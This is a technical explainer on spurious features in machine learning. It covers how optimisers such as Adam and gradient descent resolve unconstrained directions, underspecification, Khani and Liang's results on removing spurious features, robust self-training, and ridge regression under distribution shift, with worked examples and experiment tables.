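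Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, is closely related. It divides each coordinate of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. In the example, the second coordinate of the gradient is always three times the first, so the division cancels the difference. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that if some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits the data exactly, then Adam and two similar methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, converge to that multiple when the weights start at zero. The proof ignores a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. In the example, sign(Xᵀy) is (1, 1) and one quarter of it fits the data, so all three methods converge to (1/4, 1/4).

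These rules do not extend to every dataset. Sign descent is *steepest descent* with respect to the largest absolute weight, meaning that it measures a step by the largest change in any single weight. Steepest descent does not always reach the fit closest to the start in the norm that measures its steps. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with two training inputs, where the fit it reaches depends on the step size and even infinitely small steps miss the closest one.

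They do find a general rule for *mirror descent*, a family of methods that take gradient steps on a transformed version of the weights. Mirror descent reaches the fit closest to the start, as measured by a divergence determined by the transformation. The multiplicative updates in the table belong to this family and take gradient steps on the logarithms of the weights, so the logarithms move along (1, 3). Starting from (1, 1), the weights have the form (u, u³), and u + 3u³ = 1 gives u ≈ 0.54.

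For separable data under the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the weights in steepest descent converge in direction to a max-margin separator in the norm that defines the method, from any starting weights and with any sufficiently small step size. In the example with c = ±1, however, gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent (which changes one weight at a time) converge to the directions (1, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 1) respectively, and all three misclassify the flipped input.

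Researchers disagree on whether adaptive methods such as Adam cope better or worse with spurious features than gradient descent does. Wilson and colleagues construct a dataset on which adaptive methods label every new example positive, while gradient descent makes no errors. The core feature equals the label y, and two other features are always 1. Each training example also has private features that are zero in every other example. An example with label 1 has one private feature, and an example with label −1 has five. When most training examples are positive, adaptive methods give all these features weights of the same size, τ. A new example shares only the core feature and the two constant features with the training data, so its score is τ(y + 2), which is positive for both labels. Under gradient descent, the core feature appears in every training example and builds up a large weight, but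 adaptive scaling removes this advantage.

In the (c, 3c) example, adaptive scaling removes the spurious feature's advantage, so Adam's prediction of −0.5c has a smaller error than gradient descent's −0.8c. If the core feature were the larger one, with inputs (3c, c) and the second feature flipping, Adam would predict 0.5c and gradient descent 0.8c. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether the core or the spurious feature produces the larger gradients.

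Experimental results are also mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that adaptive methods generalised worse on image and language tasks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam generalised better than gradient descent on datasets with spurious correlations. Its explanation concerns nonlinear networks, where gradient descent learned a linear boundary and Adam learned a more accurate curved one, so the result does not directly test the linear mechanism.

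The choice of optimiser also matters in language models, even after pre-training. Qu and colleagues pre-trained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, a newer optimiser that takes equally large steps in all directions of a weight matrix. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimiser, and each model did better with the optimiser used to pre-train it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, differed between the optimisers by about 1% for the Adam model and 3% for the Muon model. Llama 2-7B, which was pre-trained with Adam, reached 61.7% accuracy when fine-tuned on mathematics with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. These experiments did not test a spurious feature.

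### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) brought the general problem to wide attention. In both the paper and its 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. This is broader than having an unconstrained direction, because it also covers nonlinear models and models whose training losses differ slightly. To tell such models apart, they used *stress tests*, evaluations on data that differ from the training domain in a chosen way.

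D'Amour and colleagues studied a linear case, polygenic scores, which predict a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so many of them are nearly interchangeable as predictors. The researchers built 1,000 scores from 129 clusters of such variants, using different variants to represent the same clusters. They trained the scores on 82,309 British people, then tested them on 9,662 other British people and on 14,898 people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two test groups was only 0.135, so held-out British data were not enough to identify the score that would do best elsewhere. A low correlation is expected when models are almost tied in the first group, and by itself it doesn't show that they differ much in the second.

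In their image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and settings, changing only the *random seed*, which fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. They found related problems in models for retinal images, language and kidney injury.

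*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured this variation in speech recognition by fine-tuning a model six times on 460 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings, changing only the seed. The six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out clean LibriSpeech recordings, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The model with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice.

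The initial weights cannot explain this spread, because all six runs started from the same ones. The seed could affect the results only through the order of the data and through *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, 78% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation in their main fairness measure remained, which points to data order. Data order would not change where plain gradient descent converges in linear regression, but this model was nonlinear and was trained in a single pass through the data with a variant of Adam. So the study is good evidence for underspecification, but not for the linear mechanism specifically.

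More data did not reliably reduce the effect. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the seed-to-seed standard deviation by a factor of 1.37. Adding 500 hours from a more varied part of LibriSpeech reduced the deviation on most measures, though Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data.

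## How a spurious feature changes the guess about unseen directions

Adding or deleting a feature that carries no new information also changes a model's predictions for inputs outside the reference subspace, because it changes which exact fit is shortest. Khani and Liang worked out this effect to explain why accuracy often drops when people try to fix a model by removing a spurious feature it relies on, such as words like "gay" in a toxicity classifier or the background in an object recogniser.

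Researchers already had two explanations for why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. The core features may be too noisy to predict the label on their own, so that even an ideal model would need the spurious one. Removal may also damage the core features, as when an attempt to hide a person's gender in a sports photograph also hides the barbell. Khani and Liang rule out both explanations by assuming that the core features determine the label exactly and that deleting the spurious feature leaves them unchanged. Even then, removal can raise the error if there are fewer training examples than features.

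### The weight on a redundant feature

As before, the label is y = θ*·z and the spurious feature is s = β*·z, where z contains the d core features. There is no noise, and the number of examples n is smaller than d. The *core model* uses only z, and the *full model* uses z and s. Both are minimum-norm solutions. In this section, P projects onto the span of the training values of z alone. Directions in this span are "seen", and directions orthogonal to it are "unseen".

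The core model's weights are Pθ*, the shortest ones that fit the training data. For the full model, suppose first that the weight on s is fixed at some number w. The core weights then have to account for what remains of the label, y − ws = (θ* − wβ*)·z, and the shortest weights that do so are P(θ* − wβ*). The squared length of all the weights together is

‖Pθ* − wPβ*‖² + w².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

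w = (Pθ*·Pβ*) / (1 + ‖Pβ*‖²).

Setting w = 0 would give back the core model, so the full model's weight vector is never longer than the core model's. Its squared length is smaller by (Pθ*·Pβ*)² / (1 + ‖Pβ*‖²), which is positive unless θ* and β* are orthogonal within the seen directions. The length falls because s combines several core features into one number, so a single weight on s has an effect that would otherwise require a separate weight on each feature.

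Replacing s by β*·z makes the two models comparable. The full model then acts as if its weights on z were

Pθ* + wP⊥β*.

Both models match the true weights in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, the true weights are P⊥θ*. The core model uses zero there and the full model uses wP⊥β*, and the training data support neither choice.

### An example with one training input

Khani and Liang's example has θ* = (2, 2, 2), β* = (1, 2, −2) and a single training input z = (1, 0, 0), for which y = 2 and s = 1. The core model's weights are (2, 0, 0), with squared length 4. The full model puts a weight of 1 on the first core feature and 1 on s, for a squared length of 2. Since s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the full model is equivalent to one with weights (2, 2, −2) on the core features.

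| New input z | Label | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The full model happens to be exactly right about the second feature. About the third it is worse than a guess of zero.

The core model's error on an input is 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the full model's is 4z₃. Let Σ = E[zzᵀ] on the test data. The mean squared errors are then 4(Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ + Σ₃₃) and 16Σ₃₃, so removing s lowers the error exactly when

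Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃.

Removal therefore helps groups in which the third feature varies a lot and hurts groups in which the second one does. In their preprint, Khani and Liang mistakenly name the second feature as the one whose variation makes removal helpful, and they give the condition incorrectly as 2Σ₂₃ + 3Σ₂₂ ≤ Σ₃₃. If the second and third features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, removal cuts the error from 16 to 8, although the printed condition would require 3 ≤ 1. The paper's general theorem gives the correct condition, so the mistake is confined to the example. Khani and Liang posted only one version of the preprint, in December 2020, so the mistake remains uncorrected there, and a summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog repeats the sentence about the two features.

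The units of s also matter. If a change of units multiplies s by k, the full model acts like (2, 2m, −2m) with m = 2k²/(1 + k²). At k = 1/3 this is (2, 0.4, −0.4), close to the core model, and at k = 3 it is (2, 3.6, −3.6). Deleting the feature is the limit as k goes to zero, so a developer who shrinks a suspicious feature instead of deleting it gets a milder version of the same trade-off.

### The general condition

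Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 extends the comparison to any θ*, β*, training set and test distribution. Write

a = θ*·P⊥ΣP⊥β*  and  b = β*·P⊥ΣP⊥β*.

Here b measures how much the unseen part of the spurious feature varies in the test data, and a measures how closely it varies with the unseen part of the label. The full model's mean squared error minus the core model's is

w²b − 2wa.

The full model is better when this is negative, which requires w to have the same sign as a and to be smaller in size than 2|a|/b.

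The ratio a/b is the slope we would get by regressing the unseen part of the label on the unseen part of the spurious feature, if we had labels for the test data. The core model uses a slope of zero and the full model uses w, and whichever is closer to a/b gives the lower error. The slope w is a slightly shrunken slope of the same kind, but it comes entirely from the seen directions. Keeping the feature therefore means assuming that the label and the spurious feature are related in unseen directions roughly as they were in seen ones, while removing it means assuming they are unrelated there. In the example, w is 1, while a/b is 1 for a group that varies only in the second feature and −1 for a group that varies only in the third.

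Keeping the feature s is always safe in one case, when β* is a multiple of θ*. Then s is a rescaled label, and the full model's guess in every unseen direction lies between zero and the true value.

### Balanced data and disjoint features

A popular precaution is to balance the training data so that the spurious feature is independent of the label. For toxic comments, this would mean adding examples until each identity term occurs equally often in toxic and harmless ones. To see why it does not settle the matter, let S and Y list the training values of s and y, and let the rows of Z be the training values of z. The weight on the spurious feature can then be written as

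w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

When s and y both take the values ±1, balance makes S·Y zero. But the numerator is a weighted version of this product, and the weighting depends on the core features, so w can be nonzero. Suppose there are four training examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1, with mutually orthogonal inputs z. If the two inputs with s = y have length 1 and the other two have length 2, then w = 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Short inputs need large core weights to reach their labels, and here the short inputs are the ones where s agrees with y, so the spurious feature reduces the length of the weight vector most on those examples.

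Relying on s can also increase error when the joint distribution of s and y does not change. Khani and Liang show this with θ* = (1, 0, 1, 0), β* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and two training inputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both inputs have s = 1, and their labels are 1 and 0. The new inputs, (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), also have s = 1 and labels 1 and 0. The core model predicts 0 for both, which is correct for the second. The full model predicts −1/3 for both and has a larger error on each.

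Their general result covers almost any list of spurious values S and labels Y, as long as Y is not a multiple of S and there are at least four core features. One can then construct a training set and two test sets that all share exactly these values of s and y, such that removing the spurious feature lowers the error on one test set and raises it on the other. A developer therefore cannot tell from s and y alone whether to remove the feature.

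Removing the spurious feature can increase the error even when the label and the spurious feature depend on different core features. Suppose y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₂ + z₄, and the only training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), so that y = s = 1. The core model's weights are (½, ½, 0, 0), and the full model acts like (⅓, ⅔, 0, ⅓). For the new input (0, 0, 1, 1), the label is 1, the core model predicts 0 and the full model predicts ⅓, so removing s increases the error. For (0, 0, 1, −1), the label is again 1 and the core model again predicts 0, but the full model predicts −⅓, so removing s reduces the error. The effect of removal depends on whether z₃ and z₄, which never varied in training, rise and fall together in the new data.

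Khani and Liang prove a guarantee for disjoint features when Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that the test inputs vary equally and independently in every direction. Disjointness implies θ*·β* = 0, so the dot products in the seen and unseen directions are equal in size and opposite in sign. The full model's guess about the unseen directions then always has the wrong sign, and removing the spurious feature never hurts. Few real datasets have a Σ close to the identity.

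### Changing the feature on its own

So far, s = β*·z has also held in the test data, which means none of the errors come from a change in how the spurious feature relates to the core features. Khani and Liang measure the effect of such a change with the *robust error*, the average error when an adversary sets s to the value that maximizes the error on each input while z stays fixed.

By this measure, removing s never increases the error. For an input with core features z, setting s to β*·Pz gives the full model the same prediction as the core model. Khani and Liang let the adversary set s to any value it could have for an input of bounded length, including this one, so the full model's worst-case error is at least as large as the core model's error. In their three-feature example, the full model correctly predicts 2 for (0, 1, 0) when s has its natural value of 2. It predicts 0 if the adversary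 sets s to 0, and −3 if the adversary sets s to −3.

Whether a developer should remove a spurious feature therefore depends on which failure they are worried about. Removal protects the model against changes in the feature itself, but when core features appear in new combinations, it only replaces one guess about the unseen directions with another.

### Removing one of several spurious features

With several spurious features, removing one can increase the weight on another. Khani and Liang keep θ* = (2, 2, 2) and the training input (1, 0, 0), and use two spurious features, s₁ and s₂, with weights (1, −3, 0) and (1, 0, −3). Both equal 1 in training. The full model has three features equal to 1 and gives each a weight of 2/3, so it acts like (2, −2, −2). Deleting s₂ leaves two of these features and raises the weight on s₁ to 1, so the model acts like (2, −3, 0). The error rises from 4 to 5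 for the group with input (0, 1, 0) and falls from 4 to 2 for the group with input (0, 0, 1). Deleting both spurious features would reduce the error to 2 for both groups.

The general formula for the weights is

wᵢ = (Pθ*·Pβᵢ* − Σⱼ wⱼ Pβᵢ*·Pβⱼ*) / (1 + ‖Pβᵢ*‖²),

where the sum runs over the other spurious features. When the weights are positive and the features agree in the seen directions, each one lowers the others' weights, because they compete for the same part of the label. The Stanford AI Lab summary states the resulting effect without this condition, and without it the effect can reverse. If y = z₁ + 2z₂ in the seen directions, s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = z₂ − z₁, deleting s₂ *lowers* the weight on s₁ from 0.8 to 0.5.

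Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Background and object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Many standard remedies that reduced a classifier's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on the other. Cues nobody has thought of can also remain after the known ones are removed. For example, the researchers found that ImageNet classifiers use a watermark as a sign of the class "carton", and adding a watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

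Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a group can lose accuracy even if no remaining weight grows. His linear classifier has a core feature and several spurious ones, all independent given the label. To remove a spurious feature, he replaces it with a random sign in the training data. Each feature the model still uses has a fixed weight, and the model classifies an input correctly if the features pointing to the true label have more total weight than those pointing away from it. Suppose the core feature has weight 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5. If only the watermark is misleading, the totals are 3 to 1.5 and the answer is right. Removing the background changes them to 1 to 1.5, so the answer is wrong even though the watermark's weight has not grown.

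In this model, removing more spurious features cannot lower worst-group accuracy, because every spurious feature points to the wrong label in the worst group. Alavi tested both predictions on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8%, depending on which cue was removed, and to 98.2% when both were. This guarantee does not hold in Khani and Liang's setting, where removal can harm even the worst group because of unseen directions of the core features.

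### Experiments on digits, faces and comments

Khani and Liang tested their predictions on three datasets, with few labelled examples so that many directions stayed unseen.

*Double-MNIST* places two handwritten digits side by side. The label is the left digit, and the spurious feature is the class of the right digit, which matches the left one in about 90% of cases. *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they wear earrings. In both cases, a small neural network with 128 hidden units learned from 1,000 labelled images. The full model received the spurious feature as an extra input, which the researchers multiplied by a tuned factor for CelebA. The core model received only the image, which still showed the right digit or any earrings, in keeping with the assumption that z determines s.

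The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features are 17 identity terms, which a generic placeholder replaces in the core model's input. The classifier is a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained with 500 labelled comments.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. "Attacked" is the full model's accuracy when an adversary chooses the value of the spurious feature. The last column gives the accuracy of a method called robust self-training.

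| Data and group | Share of data | Full | Core | Full, attacked | Core + self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 47.3 | 92.7 |
| Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 49.6 | 96.2 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 58.7 | 83.4 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 33.3 | 58.7 |
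| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 85.2 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 74.9 | 89.6 |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by about one point or less on all three datasets, but accuracy within groups changed much more. It fell 10.9 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rose 25.8 points for people with only earrings. Average accuracy fell because the stereotypical combinations are common in the test data. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy would still choose removal on both image datasets.

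For the comments, Khani and Liang compared accuracy across 34 groups, two for each term: the toxic comments containing it and the non-toxic ones. Removing the terms narrowed the largest gap between toxic groups from 70.1 to 28.4 points, and between non-toxic groups from 20.5 to 1.8. The biggest changes were for comments containing "gay", where accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Part of that fall occurs because the term sometimes carries information about the label, which the theory rules out, and not because of unseen directions. Some phrases are insults with one identity term and not with another, and some labels are biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

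Double-MNIST provides better evidence for the theory, because the left digit alone is nearly sufficient. With 50,000 training images, the network reached 98.3%. As Khani and Liang increased the number of training images, the difference between the full and core models shrank, for pairs of equal digits and pairs of different digits alike. We would expect this if the difference comes from unseen directions, since more data leave fewer of them. If noisy core features caused the difference, it should persist however much data one collects.

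They also trained a CelebA model with hair colour as a second spurious feature. Removing hair colour increased the accuracy loss under an attack on the earrings variable from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with only earrings and from 81.8% to 79.6% for people with only lipstick. These changes are in the predicted direction but small. Because the network is nonlinear, they fit the theory but don't show that the theory's exact mechanism caused them.

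### Robust self-training

Removing s stops the model from responding to s, but it also makes the model's guess in the unseen directions zero. *Robust self-training* makes the first change without the second. It first trains the full model on the labelled data and uses it to predict labels for a large unlabelled dataset, then trains a new model, without s, on the real and predicted labels together.

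In the linear setting, the new model's predictions exactly match the full model's whenever s = β*·z. In the example with β* = (1, 2, −2), the full model assigns labels of 2, 2 and −2 to the unlabelled inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A model that uses only z can fit these labels only with weights (2, 2, −2). In general, the new weights are Pθ* + wP⊥β*. Later changes to s don't affect the new model's predictions, because s is not one of its inputs.

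The method needs no new labels, but each unlabelled example must include the spurious feature as well as the core features, with the usual relation between them intact. The examples must also span all d core features, which requires at least d examples, and Khani and Liang assume more than d. The weights fall back to zero in any direction that the unlabelled data don't cover. If (0, 1, 0) were the only unlabelled input, the new model in the example would be (2, 2, 0).

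Unlabelled data of this kind reveal β*, the make-up of the spurious feature, but nothing about θ*. The new model therefore keeps the full model's mistakes as well as its successes, including the weight of −2 on the third feature, whose true weight is 2. The new model no longer uses the spurious feature, but that feature still influences its weights on z.

In the experiments, self-training recovered all of the lost average accuracy on Double-MNIST, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA and about half of the loss on toxic comments. The theory predicts that the self-trained model will also match the full model within every group, but on CelebA it did not. Its accuracy on people with only earrings was 58.7%, close to the core model's 59.1% and far from the full model's 33.3%. This is probably because a network has to find earrings in the picture to imitate the full model's use of them, which is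 hard for a small network. Recognising the right-hand digit in Double-MNIST is easy, and there the self-trained model stayed closer to the full model, with 56.7% accuracy on pairs of different digits. So on CelebA the method reduced the gaps between groups because it failed to copy the full model closely, and a stronger network might reproduce those gaps.

The linear theory behind the method comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that adding correctly labelled examples to the training set can also raise the error of a minimum-norm solution. Suppose the true weights on two unseen features are (3, 0). The minimum-norm guess is (0, 0), and an extra example (1, 1) with its correct label of 3 changes it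 to (1.5, 1.5). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the features are uncorrelated and the second has more than three times the variance of the first in the test data, the overall error rises. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training avoids this increase in error in noiseless linear regression.

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Khani and Liang co-authored, applies a related idea to shifted data. In one task, a model classifies land cover from satellite measurements, using labelled examples from outside Africa, and is then tested in Africa. Adding climate data as an input raised accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered it in Africa from 58.3% to 54.8%. A model that learned from the climate-based predictions, but did not take climate data as an input, kept most of the gain outside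 Africa (76.5%) and reached 59.2% in Africa. These results support the method more than Khani and Liang's explanation for it, because the extra input here can carry information about the label that the other features lack, and the paper's theory assumes enough labelled examples to cover every direction.

Extra inputs improved accuracy under shift in some cases and reduced it in others. Xie and colleagues trained a model to predict gender in CelebA, excluding people wearing hats from the labelled data. Adding seven attributes, such as makeup and beards, as inputs raised accuracy on people wearing hats from 72.6% to 77.4%. In another task, recognising cropland in states outside the labelled region, adding vegetation measurements and map coordinates lowered accuracy in those states by about six points, while adding only the vegetation measurements raised it by 1.5 points.

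## When a direction varies only a little

When a dataset has more examples than features, exactly unconstrained directions are rare, because a little measurement error makes the inputs vary in every direction. Only one set of weights then minimises the squared loss. The model can still fail under shift, because in directions where the inputs vary only slightly, the data can be outweighed by a small penalty or, if there is no penalty, by errors in the labels.

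### Shrinkage and noise along one direction

Suppose the labels are y = w*·x + ε, where w* contains the true weights and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Ridge regression adds the ridge penalty to the squared loss. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sums the loss over the training examples and gives the solution as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Here we average the loss over the n examples, so nλ replaces λ in the solution.

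Along the eigenvectors of Σ the inputs are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into one small regression per direction. Take an eigenvector with variance v, and let β be the component of w* along it. The covariance between this coordinate and the label is vβ plus an error from the label noise, and the fitted weight is

ŵ = (vβ + error) / (v + λ).

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the same formula to explain why linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations, need a penalty.

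The learned weight along a direction is v/(v + λ) times the true weight, where v is the variance along that direction and λ is the regularization strength. With λ = 0.01, the learned weight is about 99% of the true weight when the variance is 1, 50% when it is 0.01, and 1% when it is 0.0001.

The error is an average of n products of the coordinate and the label noise, so its standard deviation is σ√(v/n). Without a penalty, the formula divides the error by v, so the fitted weight has a standard deviation of σ/√(nv), which is 100 times as large at v = 0.0001 as at v = 1. With a penalty λ, the weight's standard deviation is σ√(v/n)/(v + λ), which is largest at v = λ and falls to zero as the variance shrinks below that.

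None of this matters much before a shift, because a wrong weight in a direction with little variance hardly changes any prediction. After a shift the direction may vary more. Let Σ_T be the covariance matrix of the shifted inputs, with mean zero, and let ṽᵢ be their variance along the i-th eigenvector of Σ. Averaged over the label noise, the squared difference between the model's predictions and w*·x is

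bᵀΣ_T b + (σ²/n) Σᵢ ṽᵢvᵢ/(vᵢ + λ)²,  where b = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹w*.

The first term is the *bias*, which comes from the penalty, and the second is the *variance*, which comes from the noise. The training covariance determines how large the errors in the weights are, and the shifted covariance determines how much those errors increase the prediction error.

Without a penalty, the bias is zero and the error for fixed training inputs is (σ²/n) Σᵢ ṽᵢ/vᵢ. If the inputs are random and Gaussian, the only change is that n − d − 1 replaces n, where d is the number of features (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*).

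### Two features with correlation 0.99

Let the core feature c and the spurious feature s each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the label equal c. The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of (½, ½), which lies along the direction where both features rise together, and (½, −½), which lies along their difference. The variances in these directions are 1.99 and 0.01. A penalty of λ = 0.01 looks negligible, and it leaves 99.5% of the first part. But it halves the second, so the weights become

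0.995 · (½, ½) + 0.5 · (½, −½) ≈ (0.75, 0.25).

For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 0.995. If the spurious feature flips, the input becomes (1, −1) and the prediction drops to 0.5, although the label is still 1. The data contained enough information to find the weights (1, 0), and gradient descent without a penalty would reach them, though slowly.

As the penalty λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and, as Emneby and colleagues point out, become nearly proportional to the covariances between the features and the label. A stronger penalty therefore does not simply favour whatever varies most. Here the covariances are 1 and 0.99, so the model ends up giving the two features almost equal weight.

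Whether the penalty does harm depends on the noise. In the table, the labels now include noise with variance 1, and the training inputs are assumed to have exactly the covariance above. After the shift, c and s are independent.

| Training examples | λ | Average weight on s | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 1.005 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.380 |
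| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0014 | 0.128 |

With 100 examples, the penalty cuts the shifted error by more than half, even though it makes the model rely on the spurious feature s. Without the penalty, the weight on s is zero on average but has a standard deviation of 0.71, so an individual model may give s a large weight with either sign. With 10,000 examples, the noise has mostly averaged out, and the same penalty makes the shifted error about 13 times as large.

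When a spurious correlation breaks, the variances along the eigenvectors change. If the correlation goes from 0.99 to −0.99, the eigenvectors stay the same and their variances swap.

### How much spurious correlation a ridge model learns

Bombari and Mondelli study the same effect with many core and spurious features. To measure it, they take an input, swap its core features for those of an unrelated input, and keep the spurious ones. With images, this means pasting a truck over the boat and leaving the blue background. They then compute

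C = Cov(prediction for the altered input, original label).

The new core features carry no information about the original label, so any covariance must come from the spurious features. In the two-feature example, C is the weight on s times 0.99, or about 0.245.

Without a penalty, and with enough data to make XᵀX invertible, C is zero on average over the label noise. This is because least squares returns the true weights plus an error that is linear in the noise, and the true weights on the spurious features are zero. If n grows faster than the number of features, C is also close to zero in any single fit. When data are scarce, C can be far from zero in a single fit even though its average is zero, as the table shows.

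With a penalty, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C settles near a fixed value as the dataset and the number of features grow in proportion, for Gaussian inputs whose covariance is invertible. That value is the one an infinite dataset would give with a larger penalty τ in place of λ, defined by

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Scarce data therefore act like extra regularisation. If there are half as many features as examples, τ is at most 2λ.

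For one core and one spurious feature with correlation α, the infinite-data value works out to

C = λα² / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

For small λ this is roughly λα²/(1 − α²). The denominator is again the variance of the spurious feature given the core one. With many features, the matrix Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs, called the *Schur complement*, replaces this variance. The subscripts c and s mark the core and spurious blocks of Σ. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on C grows as the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix shrinks. It also grows with the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ss, which they interpret as the simplicity of the spurious feature. A plain blue background has a few dominant patterns with large variance, and a penalty barely shrinks the weights on those patterns.

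C eventually stops growing as λ increases, because a very strong penalty drives every prediction towards zero. In the two-feature formula, C peaks at λ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99. At that λ, the weights are 0.50 and 0.43.

Developers usually choose λ by the error on held-out data from the reference distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples per feature, the λ that minimises the ordinary test loss lies in a range where C is positive and increases with λ, so a slightly smaller λ would reduce C.

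In the two-feature example this does no harm. With 100 examples, λ = 0.02 minimises the error both before and after the shift, because the true weights have equal components in the two directions. The conflict appears when other features make a stronger penalty useful. If we add 100 independent features with variance 1 that are unrelated to the label, and train on 1,000 examples, the best penalty before the shift is about 0.28. It lowers the error before the shift from 0.102 to 0.082, mainly by suppressing noise in the weights of the 100 unrelated features. But it keeps only 3% of the weight along the difference between c and s, so their weights become 0.46 and 0.42. Once c and s are independent, the error is 0.54, compared with 0.20 without a penalty.

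Bombari and Mondelli's experiments show the same pattern on images. In Color-MNIST, a set of coloured digits, they set √(1 − α²) to 0.25, so the correlation α is about 0.97. Around λ = 0.1, increasing λ still lowered the test loss but raised C, which kept rising until λ was about 10. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they used 10,000 images of boats and trucks and treated the background as the spurious feature. Holding λ at 1, they *whitened* the backgrounds to varying degrees, which evens out the variance across directions. More whitening gave a lower C and a higher test loss. The backgrounds helped prediction as long as the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

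They also trained two-layer neural networks, in which C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. Their explanation uses *random features*, a model that passes the inputs through a fixed layer of random weights and then a nonlinear function. Only the last layer is trained. They prove that a very wide model of this kind makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty that stays positive even if the developer sets none. The size of this penalty depends on how nonlinear the function is. With 800 input features and 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for the tanh function and 0.005 for a function close to a straight line. Only the tanh model learned a noticeable spurious correlation. The trained networks behaved like the random-feature models, though the proof does not cover networks whose first layer also learns.

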